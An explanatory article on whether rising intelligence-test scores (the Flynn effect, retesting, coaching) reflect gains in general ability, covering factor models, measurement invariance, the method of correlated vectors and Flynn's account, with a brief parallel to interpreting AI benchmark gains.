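# Do rising test scores mean rising general ability? The Flynn effect, test coaching and AI benchmark gains

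## General ability, test scores and two kinds of human score gain

The Flynn effect is the rise in average intelligence-test scores from one generation to the next, named after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Over most of the twentieth century, scores rose by roughly three IQ points a decade. Scores can also rise within weeks when people practise a test or take lessons aimed at it. Psychologists have long argued over whether such gains mean that people have become more able in general or only better at particular tests. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question, because new training methods often raise AI models' test scores. Psychologists have studied the question in humans for much longer, starting from an observation about how people's scores correlate across different tests.

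### Why scores on different tests go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A child with a large vocabulary is more likely than most to be good at arithmetic, at assembling puzzles and at finding the rule behind a series of shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts it among the most replicated findings in psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman summarised the pattern with factor analysis, a technique that looks for a small number of unobserved variables that could reproduce the observed correlations. A single variable, called the general factor or g, reproduces a good part of them. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test.

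A test's g loading measures how closely it follows the general factor. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007), Flynn explained the idea by noting that musical people stand further above the average on the piano than on the drums, and that a talented chef's advantage shows more in a soufflé than in scrambled eggs. Likewise, high scorers on an intelligence test beat the average person by the widest margin on the subtests with high g loadings, which tend to be the more complex ones.

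Researchers still don't agree on why the scores correlate at all. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares three explanations. The oldest is that people differ in a single underlying property that every test draws on. Sampling theory instead holds that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate to the extent that they share them. According to mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow during childhood and so become correlated without a common source. Critics of sampling theory point out that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although the theory attributes high loadings to drawing on many processes at once. They add that closely related tasks, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, sometimes correlate only modestly. As for the single-property account, a century of research has produced no agreement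 on where g comes from or how it develops. The account describes differences between individuals well but doesn't explain how the cognitive system is built.

This weakness matters for rising averages because the general factor comes from differences between people at one time. If every child tested in 1950 had scored 20 points higher on vocabulary, the average would have risen, but no correlation would have changed, since a correlation depends only on how far each person is above or below the average. A factor analysis would have found the same general factor with the same loadings. Two generations can therefore have identical factor structures and very different average scores, and the structure would not explain the difference.

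Flynn made the same point with athletics. At any one time, people with springy legs do well at both the sprint and the high jump, so the two events correlate. If young people then lose interest in jumping and take up sprinting, sprint times will improve over the years while jump heights stay the same. Correlations alone therefore can't show whether general ability has risen. That requires a model that also includes average scores.

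### The factor model and the two routes to a higher average

For one person taking one test, the simplest such model is a single line:

score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

Ability is the person's standing on the general factor, which nobody observes directly. The loading is how many points the expected test score rises for each extra point of ability. If score and ability are both in standardised units and there is only one factor, the loading equals the correlation between the test and the factor. The intercept is the expected score for someone of average ability, with the average fixed in some reference group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a methods paper on a health questionnaire, defines loading and intercept in similar terms. The residual is everything else that affects this person's score on this test, including narrower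 talents, luck and tiredness.

Now average the line over a whole generation. Residuals cancel out, and if the loadings stay the same from one generation to the next, then for each test:

change in average score = change in intercept + loading × change in average ability

Average scores can thus rise in two ways. A rise in ability raises scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading, while a rise in one test's intercept raises scores on that test alone. In an invented example with three tests on an IQ-type scale, average ability rises by 10 points in one country. In another, ability stays the same, but schools begin to teach the kind of puzzle in test C, and that test's intercept rises by 18 points.

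| | Loading | Gain when ability rises by 10 | Gain when the intercept of test C rises by 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Test B | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Test C | 0.4 | 4 | 18 |
| Average of the three | | 6 | 6 |

The overall score rises by 6 points in both countries, so it cannot distinguish them. Neither can Test C alone, since a very large rise in ability might produce an 18-point gain there. The two cases can only be distinguished by comparing the gains on several tests with those tests' g loadings. Actual gains can look quite unlike those in the middle column. Similarities and Information, two subtests of the widely used Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), have nearly the same g loading, but by Flynn's figures American children gained 24 points on Similarities over 55 years and only about three on Information.

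An intercept shift means that the score rose through something other than the general factor. The cause might be improvement in a skill worth having, an easier edition of the test or a greater readiness to guess. If people improve at spatial reasoning in general, their scores on several spatial tests will rise together. This will appear as several intercept shifts in a model with one general factor, even though the ability that improved is broader than any one test.

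Psychologists can compare scores from different groups without this worry when the test has measurement invariance, meaning that people with equal underlying ability get equal expected scores, whichever group or generation they belong to. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* illustrates this with a mathematics test. Boys and girls of equal mathematical ability should get the same score on average, but a word problem may be easier for the girls if they read better, and that item is then biased. Researchers check invariance in steps. They test whether the same factors underlie the scores in each group, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are equal. A comparison of average ability needs all three. Putnick and Bornstein (2016) warn in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* that where invariance fails,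 a construct may have a different meaning in each group, and researchers cannot meaningfully compare the groups on it.

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) applies the same check to generations. If invariance holds, one can attribute a gain in scores to a gain in the abilities the test measures, though those abilities may be narrower than g.

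### The Flynn effect

An IQ score compares a person's performance with that of a large sample of people who took the test when it was new. Test publishers set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15. They reset the scale with each new edition, so the published average doesn't climb steadily as performance rises. Researchers detect the rise in two other ways.

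One way to measure score gains between generations is to give the same people an old and a new edition of a test. Each edition compares them with a sample from its own time, so if the population has improved, they will score higher on the old edition. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, include a typical case: 240 Americans averaged 102.9 on the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) and 100.0 on the fourth, a gain of 2.6 points a decade. The other way is to give one unchanged test to successive generations. The first method can mislead because a new edition may differ from the old in content as well as in its reference sample, and the second because a study that runs for decades may gradually recruit different kinds of people.

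Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on the same children, 1,187 twins from the Louisville area. Researchers tested the twins between the ages of 7 and 15, on three editions of the WISC, from 1957 to 1999. Children born later scored about three points higher per decade. Scores also dropped when a new edition came into use, by about 11 points in total over the two changes of edition. The study then separated the two routes by estimating the gain that reached each subtest through the general factor and any gain or shortfall specific to that subtest. Gains on eight of the 11 subtests differed from what their loadings would predict, mostly by small to moderate amounts. However, the single-factor model fitted the data poorly by some of the usual measures, so the exact size of each difference is uncertain.

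Psychologists noticed rising scores long before Flynn, but in the 1930s and 1940s they mostly attributed them to statistical artefacts or unrepresentative samples (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015, *One Century of Global IQ Gains*). Flynn's papers of 1984 and 1987 gave the first systematic account of the gains, first within the United States and then across countries. In November 1984 he received data from a Dutch researcher showing very large gains among Dutch males in a single generation. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray later coined the term "Flynn effect" in *The Bell Curve*.

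Pietschnig and Voracek also made the broadest measurement of the Flynn effect, pooling 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. They sorted the results by type of test. Fluid tests consist of reasoning problems that need almost no prior knowledge, such as continuing a number series. Crystallised tests measure knowledge, such as the meaning of a word. Spatial tests involve rotating objects in the mind, and full-scale IQ averages over a battery of subtests.

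| Type of test | Average gain in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Fluid | 4.1 |
| Spatial | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | 2.1 |

In a separate 2014 meta-analysis, Trahan and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.3 points a decade overall, and about 2.9 for comparisons that used modern editions of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet intelligence tests. At the full-scale rate, the average rose by about two standard deviations in a century, so a person of average performance in 2013 would have scored near 130 against the norms of 1909. Few psychologists would take this to mean that the average person now is as intelligent as the top one in fifty were then, and much of the dispute over the Flynn effect comes from the difficulty of saying what the rise does mean.

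Scores have risen at an uneven rate. Pietschnig and Voracek estimate gains of less than one point a decade at the start of the twentieth century, more than seven from the 1920s to the mid-1930s, about two from then until 1947, and three from 1947 to the mid-1970s. The rise has slowed since then. Crystallised scores hardly changed between 1987 and 2011, while fluid scores kept rising at about half their long-run rate.

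Scores have fallen in some countries. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* reports that Danish averages rose from the early 1960s, peaked in the early 1990s and then declined. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* discusses one proposed explanation, that improvements in things like nutrition around birth and medical care have already produced most of the gains they can.

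The newest figure for American adults is also low. Winter and colleagues compared the fourth and fifth editions of the WAIS in 186 people and found a gap of 1.9 points, or 1.2 a decade. A second comparison, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same rate. Both samples are small. The fifth edition also computes full-scale IQ from seven subtests instead of ten and gives less weight to working memory and processing speed. Scores on different subtests have risen at different rates, so changing the mix can by itself alter the apparent Flynn effect. The slowdown is probably real, since many countries show one, but these two studies are not enough to determine its size in the United States.

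### Coaching and retesting

The Flynn effect takes decades and compares different people. Scores can also rise within weeks when the same people retake a test. Winter and colleagues collect figures for 201 people who took the fifth edition of the WAIS twice, about a month apart. On the second test, those under 70 scored 3.7 points higher on average, and those aged 70 and over scored 2.3 points higher. With no instruction, the younger groups gained more in a month than the Flynn effect usually adds in a decade.

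These people probably scored higher because they had seen the tasks before, not because they had become more intelligent in a month. Nonverbal problems depend partly on being new to the test-taker. Winter and colleagues write that a second sitting of a Wechsler test typically inflates nonverbal scores by 7 to 10 points and verbal scores by only 2 to 3. In terms of the factor model, the intercepts of some subtests have risen far more than those of others. Psychologists who diagnose intellectual disability have to allow for this gain, and in American capital cases a few points can decide whether a court may impose the death penalty.

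Coaching adds deliberate instruction to the familiarity that comes from retaking a test. A tutor can teach the item types, the common traps and how best to use the time, and may also teach some of the knowledge or reasoning that the test is meant to measure. This makes coached gains harder to interpret than retesting gains. A pupil who learns algebra for an examination and one who learns only to eliminate unlikely options may raise their scores by the same amount, though the second has gained little outside the examination. Telling these gains apart requires a test of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that nobody practised or taught, which researchers have measured for several kinds of coaching and practice.

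### The question for AI models

AI models are tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which makes it more likely to repeat what earned the reward. When a new method of either kind raises benchmark scores, the equation for average scores applies with models in place of people. The method may have raised a general capability factor, the counterpart of g that can be estimated from differences between models, in which case scores should rise across many benchmarks, each in proportion to its loading. Or it may have raised the intercepts of the benchmarks closest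 to what the developers trained on, in which case a model's scores on those benchmarks could rise a lot while its performance on other work hardly changed.

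## The case that score gains are not gains in general ability

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case that the Flynn effect is not a rise in general ability (g). He accepted that scores had risen but pointed to growing familiarity with tests and better test-taking skills, and he distinguished gains in IQ from gains in g. As Rushton and Jensen (2010) recall in *The rise and fall of the Flynn Effect*, he therefore expected the gains to have no significant effect on how intelligently people act in the real world.

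The equation for average scores implies that if only general ability had risen, the subtests with the highest g loadings would have gained most, but they did not. Linda Gottfredson, an intelligence researcher at the University of Delaware, raised this with Flynn in 2007 in *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Flynn agreed about the pattern of gains but concluded that g is a poor guide to change over time, while Gottfredson thought that something other than g had probably risen. She cited John Carroll's model of human abilities, in which g stands above a number of narrower abilities. A generation could improve at one of those, and at the tests that draw on it, while g stayed the same.

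Gottfredson also objected to taking the size of the gains literally. IQ scores are only relative, and the number of correct answers does not correspond to a fixed amount of ability. Reaction times, by contrast, are measured in milliseconds, which have a true zero and equal steps. She wrote that psychologists might have explained the Flynn effect long ago if earlier generations had left records of their reaction times.

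The sceptics' argument assumes that a real rise in ability would be largest on the tests with the highest g loadings, and Jensen offered evidence for this from children, who become more able as they grow. Jensen (1999), a reply to Rushton about his book *The g Factor*, described a then-unpublished study that compared schoolchildren one or two years apart in age on a large and varied set of tests. The older children's advantage was greatest on the tests with the highest g loadings. Schooling also differs from one year to the next, so the comparison doesn't isolate growth in ability. Still, the result suggests that the expected pattern appears when ability grows broadly, and the sceptics can fairly ask why successive generations don't show it.

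### The method of correlated vectors

Jensen checked for the pattern with the method of correlated vectors, where a vector is a list with one number for each subtest. Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts (2004) set out the steps in *Two failures of Spearman's hypothesis*. To compare two generations, researchers factor-analyse each generation's scores separately and check that the two lists of g loadings are nearly alike. They then express the gain on each subtest in standard deviations, so that subtests with different scoring scales can be compared. Finally, they correlate the gains with the loadings. A correlation near +1 means that gains rise closely in line with g loadings, and a negative one means that the less g-loaded subtests tended to gain more. Rushton called a clear positive correlation a "Jensen effect". Psychologists have used the method mainly in the dispute over why ethnic groups differ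 in average scores, and most criticism of it arose there.

Jensen called the method a screening tool, which shows where to look for causes but can't establish them. He valued it partly because researchers can use it even when a study reports gains but no loadings, by taking the loadings from the test publisher's reference sample.

The correlation, however, is calculated across subtests, not people. A study of 10,000 children who took 11 subtests gives only 11 pairs of numbers, and testing more children makes each pair more accurate but does not add more pairs. With 11 pairs, a correlation must be above about 0.60 or below about −0.60 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

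In 1999 Rushton applied the method to five sets of gains on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children. He used g loadings from both the revised edition (WISC-R) and the third edition (WISC-III). This produced ten correlations, which Rushton and Jensen reprint.

| Gains | Correlation with WISC-R loadings | Correlation with WISC-III loadings |
|---|---|---|
| United States, first edition to WISC-R | −0.38 | −0.35 |
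| United States, WISC-R to WISC-III | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Germany | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Austria | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Scotland | −0.22 | −0.73 |

All ten correlations are negative, and they average −0.33. Differences in the subtests' reliability don't explain this, since nine of the ten remain negative after Rushton's adjustment for reliability. But Rushton and Jensen overstate the evidence when they put the odds of a chance result below one in 100,000. They pooled the ten results with a formula that assumes independent tests, but the two lists of loadings correlate at 0.94, and the lists of gains correlate with one another at between 0.46 and 0.86. Only one of the ten correlations, Scotland's −0.73, would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on its own. The other list of loadings gives −0.22 for the same gains. Two lists of loadings this similar cannot give such different results,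 so either the two calculations used different subtests or one of the figures is wrong.

Most other data also suggest that the gains are not in g. In Estonia, where children aged 12 to 14 took the same national intelligence test in the 1930s and the 1990s, the correlation between subtests' g loadings and their score gains was −0.40. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2007), in *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, found small to modest negative correlations on two Dutch batteries. *The Flynn effect, group differences, and g loadings* (2013), by te Nijenhuis, adds American and Dutch data in which the average correlation is small and negative. In a review of the subject, Williams (2013) notes that some researchers have found gains on g, but more have found that the gains have no g loading.

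The fullest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier's *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), which included every study that had at least seven subtests and reported the correlation between subtests' g loadings and their score gains. Across five papers, with 11 data points and 16,663 people, the corrected correlation was −0.38. Subtests with higher g loadings therefore tended to gain less, but loadings account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in gains between subtests (the square of the correlation). Differences in how or where the studies were done explained none of the variation between them, though such effects would be hard to detect with 11 data points.

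### Retest gains and the statistical corrections

Retesting gives a much stronger result. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier pooled 64 studies in which a total of 26,990 people took a Dutch, British or American intelligence battery twice. For each battery, they correlated the subtests' g loadings with the score gains between sittings. The corrected correlation was −1.00, the lowest value a correlation can take, and they concluded that the gains contained no g.

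Such a result fits the Wechsler tests, where the nonverbal subtests have lower g loadings on average and show the largest gains at a second sitting. More generally, it may also arise because a subtest with a low loading depends less on general ability and more on its own particular skills, so people who learn those skills at the first sitting benefit more at the second.

The same paper describes a training study in South Africa that used Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. Across the test's items, the correlation between gains and g loadings was −0.39.

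The −1.00 for retesting and the −0.38 for the Flynn effect are estimates of the correlations researchers would find with perfect data, not correlations that anyone observed. Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek (2018), in *Analysing group differences in intelligence using the psychometric meta-analytic method*, list the five things such estimates correct for: sampling error, unreliable loadings, unreliable gains, a narrow range of loadings, and tests that measure g imperfectly. To correct for sampling error, meta-analysts give larger studies more weight and work out how much of the disagreement between studies could be chance. The other corrections generally move the correlation away from zero.

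Meta-analysts correct for unreliability because random error in either list makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so if both are 0.80, an observed −0.40 becomes −0.50. They also correct for a narrow range. Most subtests in an intelligence battery have fairly high g loadings, and a correlation looks weaker when one of the two quantities hardly varies, so they scale it up. Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek think that the −0.39 from the training study might easily become −0.60 after full correction.

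Such corrections are standard practice in personnel psychology. They cannot turn a positive correlation negative, so the minus sign comes from the data. The size of the correlation is less certain, because any error in the assumed reliabilities or ranges carries over into the corrected figure. The −1.00 is good evidence that low-loading subtests gain most from retesting, but weaker evidence that the relation is perfect.

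### How the correlation can mislead

The sceptics' inference has a more serious weakness that corrections don't fix. The table adds two cases to the earlier invented example of three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives the correlation between loadings and gains for each case.

| What changed | Gain on test A (0.8) | Gain on test B (0.6) | Gain on test C (0.4) | Correlation with loadings |
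|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises by 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | +1.00 |
| Intercept of test C rises by 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | −0.87 |
| Ability rises by 10 and intercept of test C by 18 | 8 | 6 | 22 | −0.80 |
| Intercept of test A rises by 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | +0.87 |

When schools teach the puzzles in test C and nothing else changes, the correlation is −0.87. If general ability also rises by 10 points, a very large rise, the correlation is still −0.80. A researcher who had only the correlations would conclude in both cases that general ability had not risen, and would be wrong in the second. The method can also err in the other direction, because teaching the content of test A produces a strongly positive correlation even though general ability has not risen.

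Psychologists have shown that both errors occur in practice. Ashton and Lee (2005), in *Problems with the method of correlated vectors*, showed that a variable can be strongly related to g and still yield a correlation of zero if it is also related to other abilities. Jensen himself gave the example of inspection time, which is how long a person needs to look at two lines to see which is longer. It correlates with IQ and with g, but it produces no Jensen effect because it is more closely tied to a narrower factor of perceptual speed.

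Conor Dolan, Ellen Hamaker, Gitta Lubke and their co-authors focused on false positives. If g were the only source of a difference in average scores, the correlation would be exactly +1, apart from sampling error. But a high correlation can also arise in other ways. The method checks only this one consequence of the factor model, not whether the whole model fits the scores or whether a rival model fits them better. Dolan and colleagues reanalysed two published datasets, from the Netherlands and South Africa, in which correlations between 0.42 and 0.87 had persuaded earlier researchers that g explained most of the difference between groups. When they fitted the full factor model, they found that the tests had not measured the same thing in the groups, so they could not tell what part g had played.

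The method is even less reliable with single test items. In *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, Wicherts (2017) compared two groups on the 60 items of a Raven test, but replaced the second group's answers with answers to questionnaires about anger, anxiety or personality. The result still indicated that the difference between the groups was on g. This happens partly because researchers use an item's correlation with the total score as its g loading, and that correlation depends on how hard the item is for the group. Nearly everyone in an able group passes an easy item, so it barely separates them and appears to have a low loading. The −0.39 from the South African training study came from item scores, so it has this problem too. The retest and Flynn-effect meta-analyses avoid it because they used whole subtests.

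Jensen, Rushton and te Nijenhuis base their argument about rising scores on low and negative correlations, so a method that sometimes credits g wrongly does less harm to their case than one that often misses real changes in general ability. Their own later work gives some reason to think the method does miss such changes. *Spearman's hypothesis tested comparing Korean young adults with various other groups* (te Nijenhuis, Choi and colleagues, 2019) collected results for many influences on test scores, and found correlations near zero for iodine deficiency, prenatal exposure to alcohol and traumatic brain injury. It seems more likely that these do affect general ability and the method fails to detect it than that none of them has an effect.

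### Which tests are in the battery

A test's g loading measures how well the test correlates with whatever the other tests in the battery have in common, so it depends on which other tests are included. If six of the seven tests in a battery were vocabulary tests, the general factor would be largely verbal and the one puzzle would have a low loading. The reverse would hold if six were puzzles. Ashton and Lee warn that the method's result can therefore vary widely from one collection of subtests to another.

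Pietschnig and Voracek found that fluid scores rose about twice as fast as crystallised ones during the Flynn effect. In the Wechsler batteries, the verbal subtests, several of which test knowledge, have higher g loadings on average. Slow gains on high-loading verbal subtests and faster gains on some of the others are enough to produce a negative correlation between g loadings and score gains. With the same historical gains, a battery that included more abstract reasoning could produce a positive correlation.

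In *The secular increase in test scores is a "Jensen effect"*, Colom, Juan-Espinosa and García (2001) compared generations in Spain on the Differential Aptitude Tests and found a correlation of +0.71 between g loadings and score gains. They concluded that Rushton was right about crystallised tests and wrong about fluid ones.

Working with the economist William Dickens, Flynn reversed the sign of the correlation between g loadings and score gains on Rushton's own subtests, from −0.33 to +0.50. He replaced the usual loadings with each subtest's correlation with Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test on which people had made the largest gains. Rushton and Jensen object that he picked a measure of g to suit his conclusion, dropped one subtest without giving a reason and was left with ten, too few for a significant result. Flynn conceded that the data were not robust. But nearly all of Rushton's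 separate correlations are also too small to be significant, and Rushton also had to choose a measure of g. Extracting g from the Wechsler subtests is standard and less arbitrary than Flynn's choice, but the result still depends on the balance of subtests the publisher chose.

### The sceptics' replies

Te Nijenhuis and van den Hoek reply that the critics attack a straw man, since they discuss single correlations and ignore the corrected, pooled version. They also cite the many negative correlations in the literature as proof against Peter Schönemann's older charge that the method automatically yields positive results. That answers Schönemann but not Ashton and Lee, who argued that the method can miss a real link with g. Pooling does not help much either. It reduces random error, but if low-loading subtests have gained from some influence of their own in every country, an average over countries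 will contain the same distortion as each study. Wicherts adds that, when he wrote, nobody had formally studied the technical details of the pooled version. He also quotes te Nijenhuis's admission, in *The Flynn effect, group differences, and g loadings*, that the method "is not a strong statistic".

Rushton and Jensen defend it more modestly. They say nobody claims that the data prove anything about g, only that they look as one would expect if g were at work. By that standard, one would expect negative correlations if the gains did not come from g, but also if g had risen and other things had risen more.

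The sceptics have better evidence that does not depend on the method. Wicherts, a leading critic of the method, and his colleagues ran stricter factor-model tests and found that measurement invariance typically fails between generations. This is evidence that the score gains are not simply gains in g. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) and Rushton and Jensen both cite these tests as a second line of evidence.

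Te Nijenhuis has also moved some way from the claim that the gains are empty. In the 2019 paper, te Nijenhuis and colleagues sort influences on test scores by the correlations they produce. Cultural influences such as retesting and training give strongly negative correlations, while biological but non-genetic ones such as nutrition should give correlations near zero. They interpret the −0.38 for the Flynn effect as a mixture of the two, so people's brains may have developed better over the century while people also became more used to tests. They admit that a single influence can raise or lower the correlation, depending on whether it acts on a high-loading or a low-loading ability. That makes their interpretation hard to refute, and −0.38 would fit many other mixtures.

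The sceptics are right that a rise in g alone cannot have produced the gains. The gains on Similarities and Information differ widely although their g loadings are nearly equal, which is enough to show this without the method of correlated vectors. But g may also have risen. The correlation between gains and g loadings depends on how gains differ from one subtest to another. Adding five points to every subtest would leave it unchanged, so it tells us little about how much the whole battery has risen. A real rise in general ability is implausible within the month between two sittings of a test, but much easier to believe between generations, because schooling, health and family life all changed.

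## The case that the gains are real improvements in thinking

Flynn agreed with the sceptics that the gains do not follow g loadings, but he came to believe that people became much better at certain kinds of thinking during the twentieth century, and that this matters whether or not general ability also rose. For about 15 years after his first paper on the gains, he had treated them mainly as evidence that IQ tests cannot compare the intelligence of different generations.

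### Why Flynn first doubted the tests

The early American data puzzled Flynn. White Americans gained about 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, yet in the last two decades of that period high school students' scores fell on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which colleges use for admissions. As Flynn recalled in *Searching for Justice* (1999), students seemed to be getting much brighter without learning any more. Other scholars later disputed the decline, but none claimed an improvement nearly as large as the IQ gains.

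Jensen told Flynn privately that better schooling might explain the gains, since the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests include material that children learn in class. He expected no gains on tests like Raven's Progressive Matrices, which he considered the purest measures of g. Flynn also expected little gain on them. He then collected results from 14 countries, some of which had tested nearly every young man for military service. The largest gains were on tests like Raven's, at about 18 points in 30 years.

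Flynn could not believe that people had become as much more intelligent as their scores suggested. He imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 who taught from 1952 to 1982, while Dutch scores rose by 20 points. At the start she would have been brighter than 75 per cent of her senior pupils. By 1967 they would have been her equals, and by 1982 75 per cent of them would have been brighter than she was. He doubted that Dutch teachers had seen this happen. Jensen had offered an analogy that fitted this view, in which shadows measured at the same hour rank people's heights correctly, but anyone who compares noon shadows with evening ones will think that people have grown.

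At this stage Flynn still thought the gains looked like gains in g, since they appeared on the tests that supposedly measured g best. He also rejected the idea that schools had raised scores without raising g. If schools had taught children to solve problems in general, he argued, they would have taught g itself, and the lack of matching real-world achievements would be just as hard to explain. He resolved this problem by examining the subtests one at a time. By 2007, he was calling whether IQ gains are intelligence gains "the wrong question", because it assumes that thinking improves in every respect or not at all.

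### How correlated skills can rise separately

In *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a 2006 lecture, Flynn expanded his comparison with athletics by adding the hurdles to the sprint and the high jump. In his example, all three events have similar loadings on a general factor of athletic ability. Sprinting then becomes fashionable, and over 30 years performance improves by one standard deviation in the sprint, by half a standard deviation in the hurdles and not at all in the high jump.

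A coach can explain this pattern, though the correlations cannot. Sprinting speed helps a hurdler between the hurdles, though hurdlers must also control their stride. High jumpers who run at the bar at full speed mistime the jump. Flynn calls two skills functionally related when improving one improves the other. Two skills can correlate strongly between people without being related in this way.

He applied the same reasoning to the gains of American children on the WISC between 1947 and 2002.

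| Subtest | What the child does | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Answers general knowledge questions | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic | Solves sums put in words | 2.3 |
| Vocabulary | Explains what words mean | 4.4 |
| Comprehension | Answers questions about everyday situations | 11.0 |
| Picture Completion | Finds what is missing from a picture | 11.7 |
| Block Design | Copies a pattern with blocks | 15.9 |
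| Object Assembly | Puts together a cut-up object | 17.4 (partly estimated) |
| Coding | Copies symbols against the clock | 18.0 |
| Picture Arrangement | Puts pictures in order to tell a story | 21.5 (partly estimated) |
| Similarities | Says how two things are alike | 23.9 |
| Full-scale IQ | | 17.6 |

The full-scale gain exceeds the average subtest gain because a moderate advantage on all ten subtests is rarer than the same advantage on one. Information, Arithmetic and Vocabulary rose little, although they share a verbal factor with Similarities, which rose more. Flynn argues that this is because the first three depend on what children learn at school or from reading, while Similarities requires them to work out an answer on the spot.

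American schools had begun to give young children Raven's-type puzzles in the hope of improving their mathematics, since scores on the two correlate. Flynn thought this a waste of time, because Raven's scores had risen by about 27.5 points while Arithmetic scores had barely moved. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because American data on Raven's were scant and he estimated that gain from other countries. Some other change, such as less practice at mental calculation, may also have lowered Arithmetic scores, which could have hidden a benefit from better reasoning.

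His reply to the claim that people had merely become used to tests is more convincing. Repeated testing raises scores by a few points at first and then by much less, so gains from familiarity should have faded. Instead, American scores rose steadily from 1932, before testing was common, and kept rising after IQ tests had become less popular. Dutch gains accelerated from 1952 to 1982. People may still have become familiar with puzzles through toys, games and schoolbooks, and that familiarity could have kept growing for decades.

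### What people learned to do

Flynn thought the spread of science had changed what people regard as a sensible answer. If someone had asked an American boy in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common, he would probably have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child says both are mammals. The WISC scoring rules favor the modern answer, giving two points for a general category and at most one for a shared property or use. On an item about liberty and justice that the publisher later dropped, a child earned two points for saying both are ideals and none for saying both are what we have in America.

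Flynn worked out how much this habit alone could lower a score. Children who never named a category could earn at most about half marks on Similarities, which would put the best of them at the 25th percentile of today's 14-year-olds. If the average child in 1900 earned half as many marks as that, the equivalent IQ would be 70. But extending the rapid gains on Similarities and Raven's back to 1900 gives an average IQ of about 50. Flynn concluded that people had also become better at solving unfamiliar problems.

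The other change Flynn described was a willingness to reason about things one has never seen. The psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed peasants in remote parts of Russia. He told one man that bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Flynn points out that such people used logic all the time to reason about things they knew.

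Raven's requires people to apply logic to abstract shapes. Irene Styles followed 60 children for four years and compared their answers on Raven's with their progress through Jean Piaget's stages of reasoning. Twenty of the test's 60 items required a child to be at or near the formal stage, at which people can reason about relations between relations. Someone who reasoned well about concrete things but had not reached the formal stage would therefore get about 40 items right, which was the 38th percentile for American 14-year-olds around 1982. Flynn used this to argue that people in 1900 could have scored very low on Raven's and still managed their lives perfectly well.

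This account fits Similarities and Raven's, but Flynn devised it after seeing the gains, and Luria's peasants are only indirect evidence about Americans in 1900. The account also doesn't obviously explain the 18-point gain on Coding, which requires speed and accuracy but little abstraction. The spread of scientific thinking is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

### Evidence that environments raise scores

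Flynn's explanation requires the gains to come from people's surroundings, not from changes in which families have children. The best evidence comes from Norway, where the armed forces test most young men and official registers show which of them are brothers. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), by Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of the Frisch Centre for Economic Research in Oslo, uses these records for men born between 1962 and 1991. If less able parents had started having a larger share of the children, the national average would have fallen, but brothers' scores would not have changed with their year of birth, because younger brothers do not, on average, inherit worse genes than older ones.

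*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), a shorter account by Bratsberg and Rogeberg, compares the trend in scores across families with the trend within them. Across families, the average score of first-born sons rose until the 1975 birth year and then fell. To measure the trend within families, Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers, allowing for the slightly lower scores that later-born sons usually get. Brothers' scores also rose and then fell, with the same turning point, but the fall was much smaller than across families.

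They then examined families whose first two children were boys and adjusted for three further things. The first was regression to the mean, since the brother of a very high scorer usually scores closer to the average. The second was change over time in the gap between first and second sons. The third was missing scores, which became more common in later years, mostly among men whose brothers had scored low. After these adjustments, the trend within families matched the trend across families.

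This rules out changes in family make-up as the main cause of either the rise or the fall. Bratsberg and Rogeberg acknowledge that it does not identify the environmental cause. It also cannot show that people's thinking changed, because brothers born ten years apart take the test about ten years apart. If a word on the vocabulary test has gone out of use by then, the younger brother is at a disadvantage. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* summarises a newer Norwegian study, which suggests that changes in the tests' properties and greater specialisation may explain the trends better than changes in intelligence.

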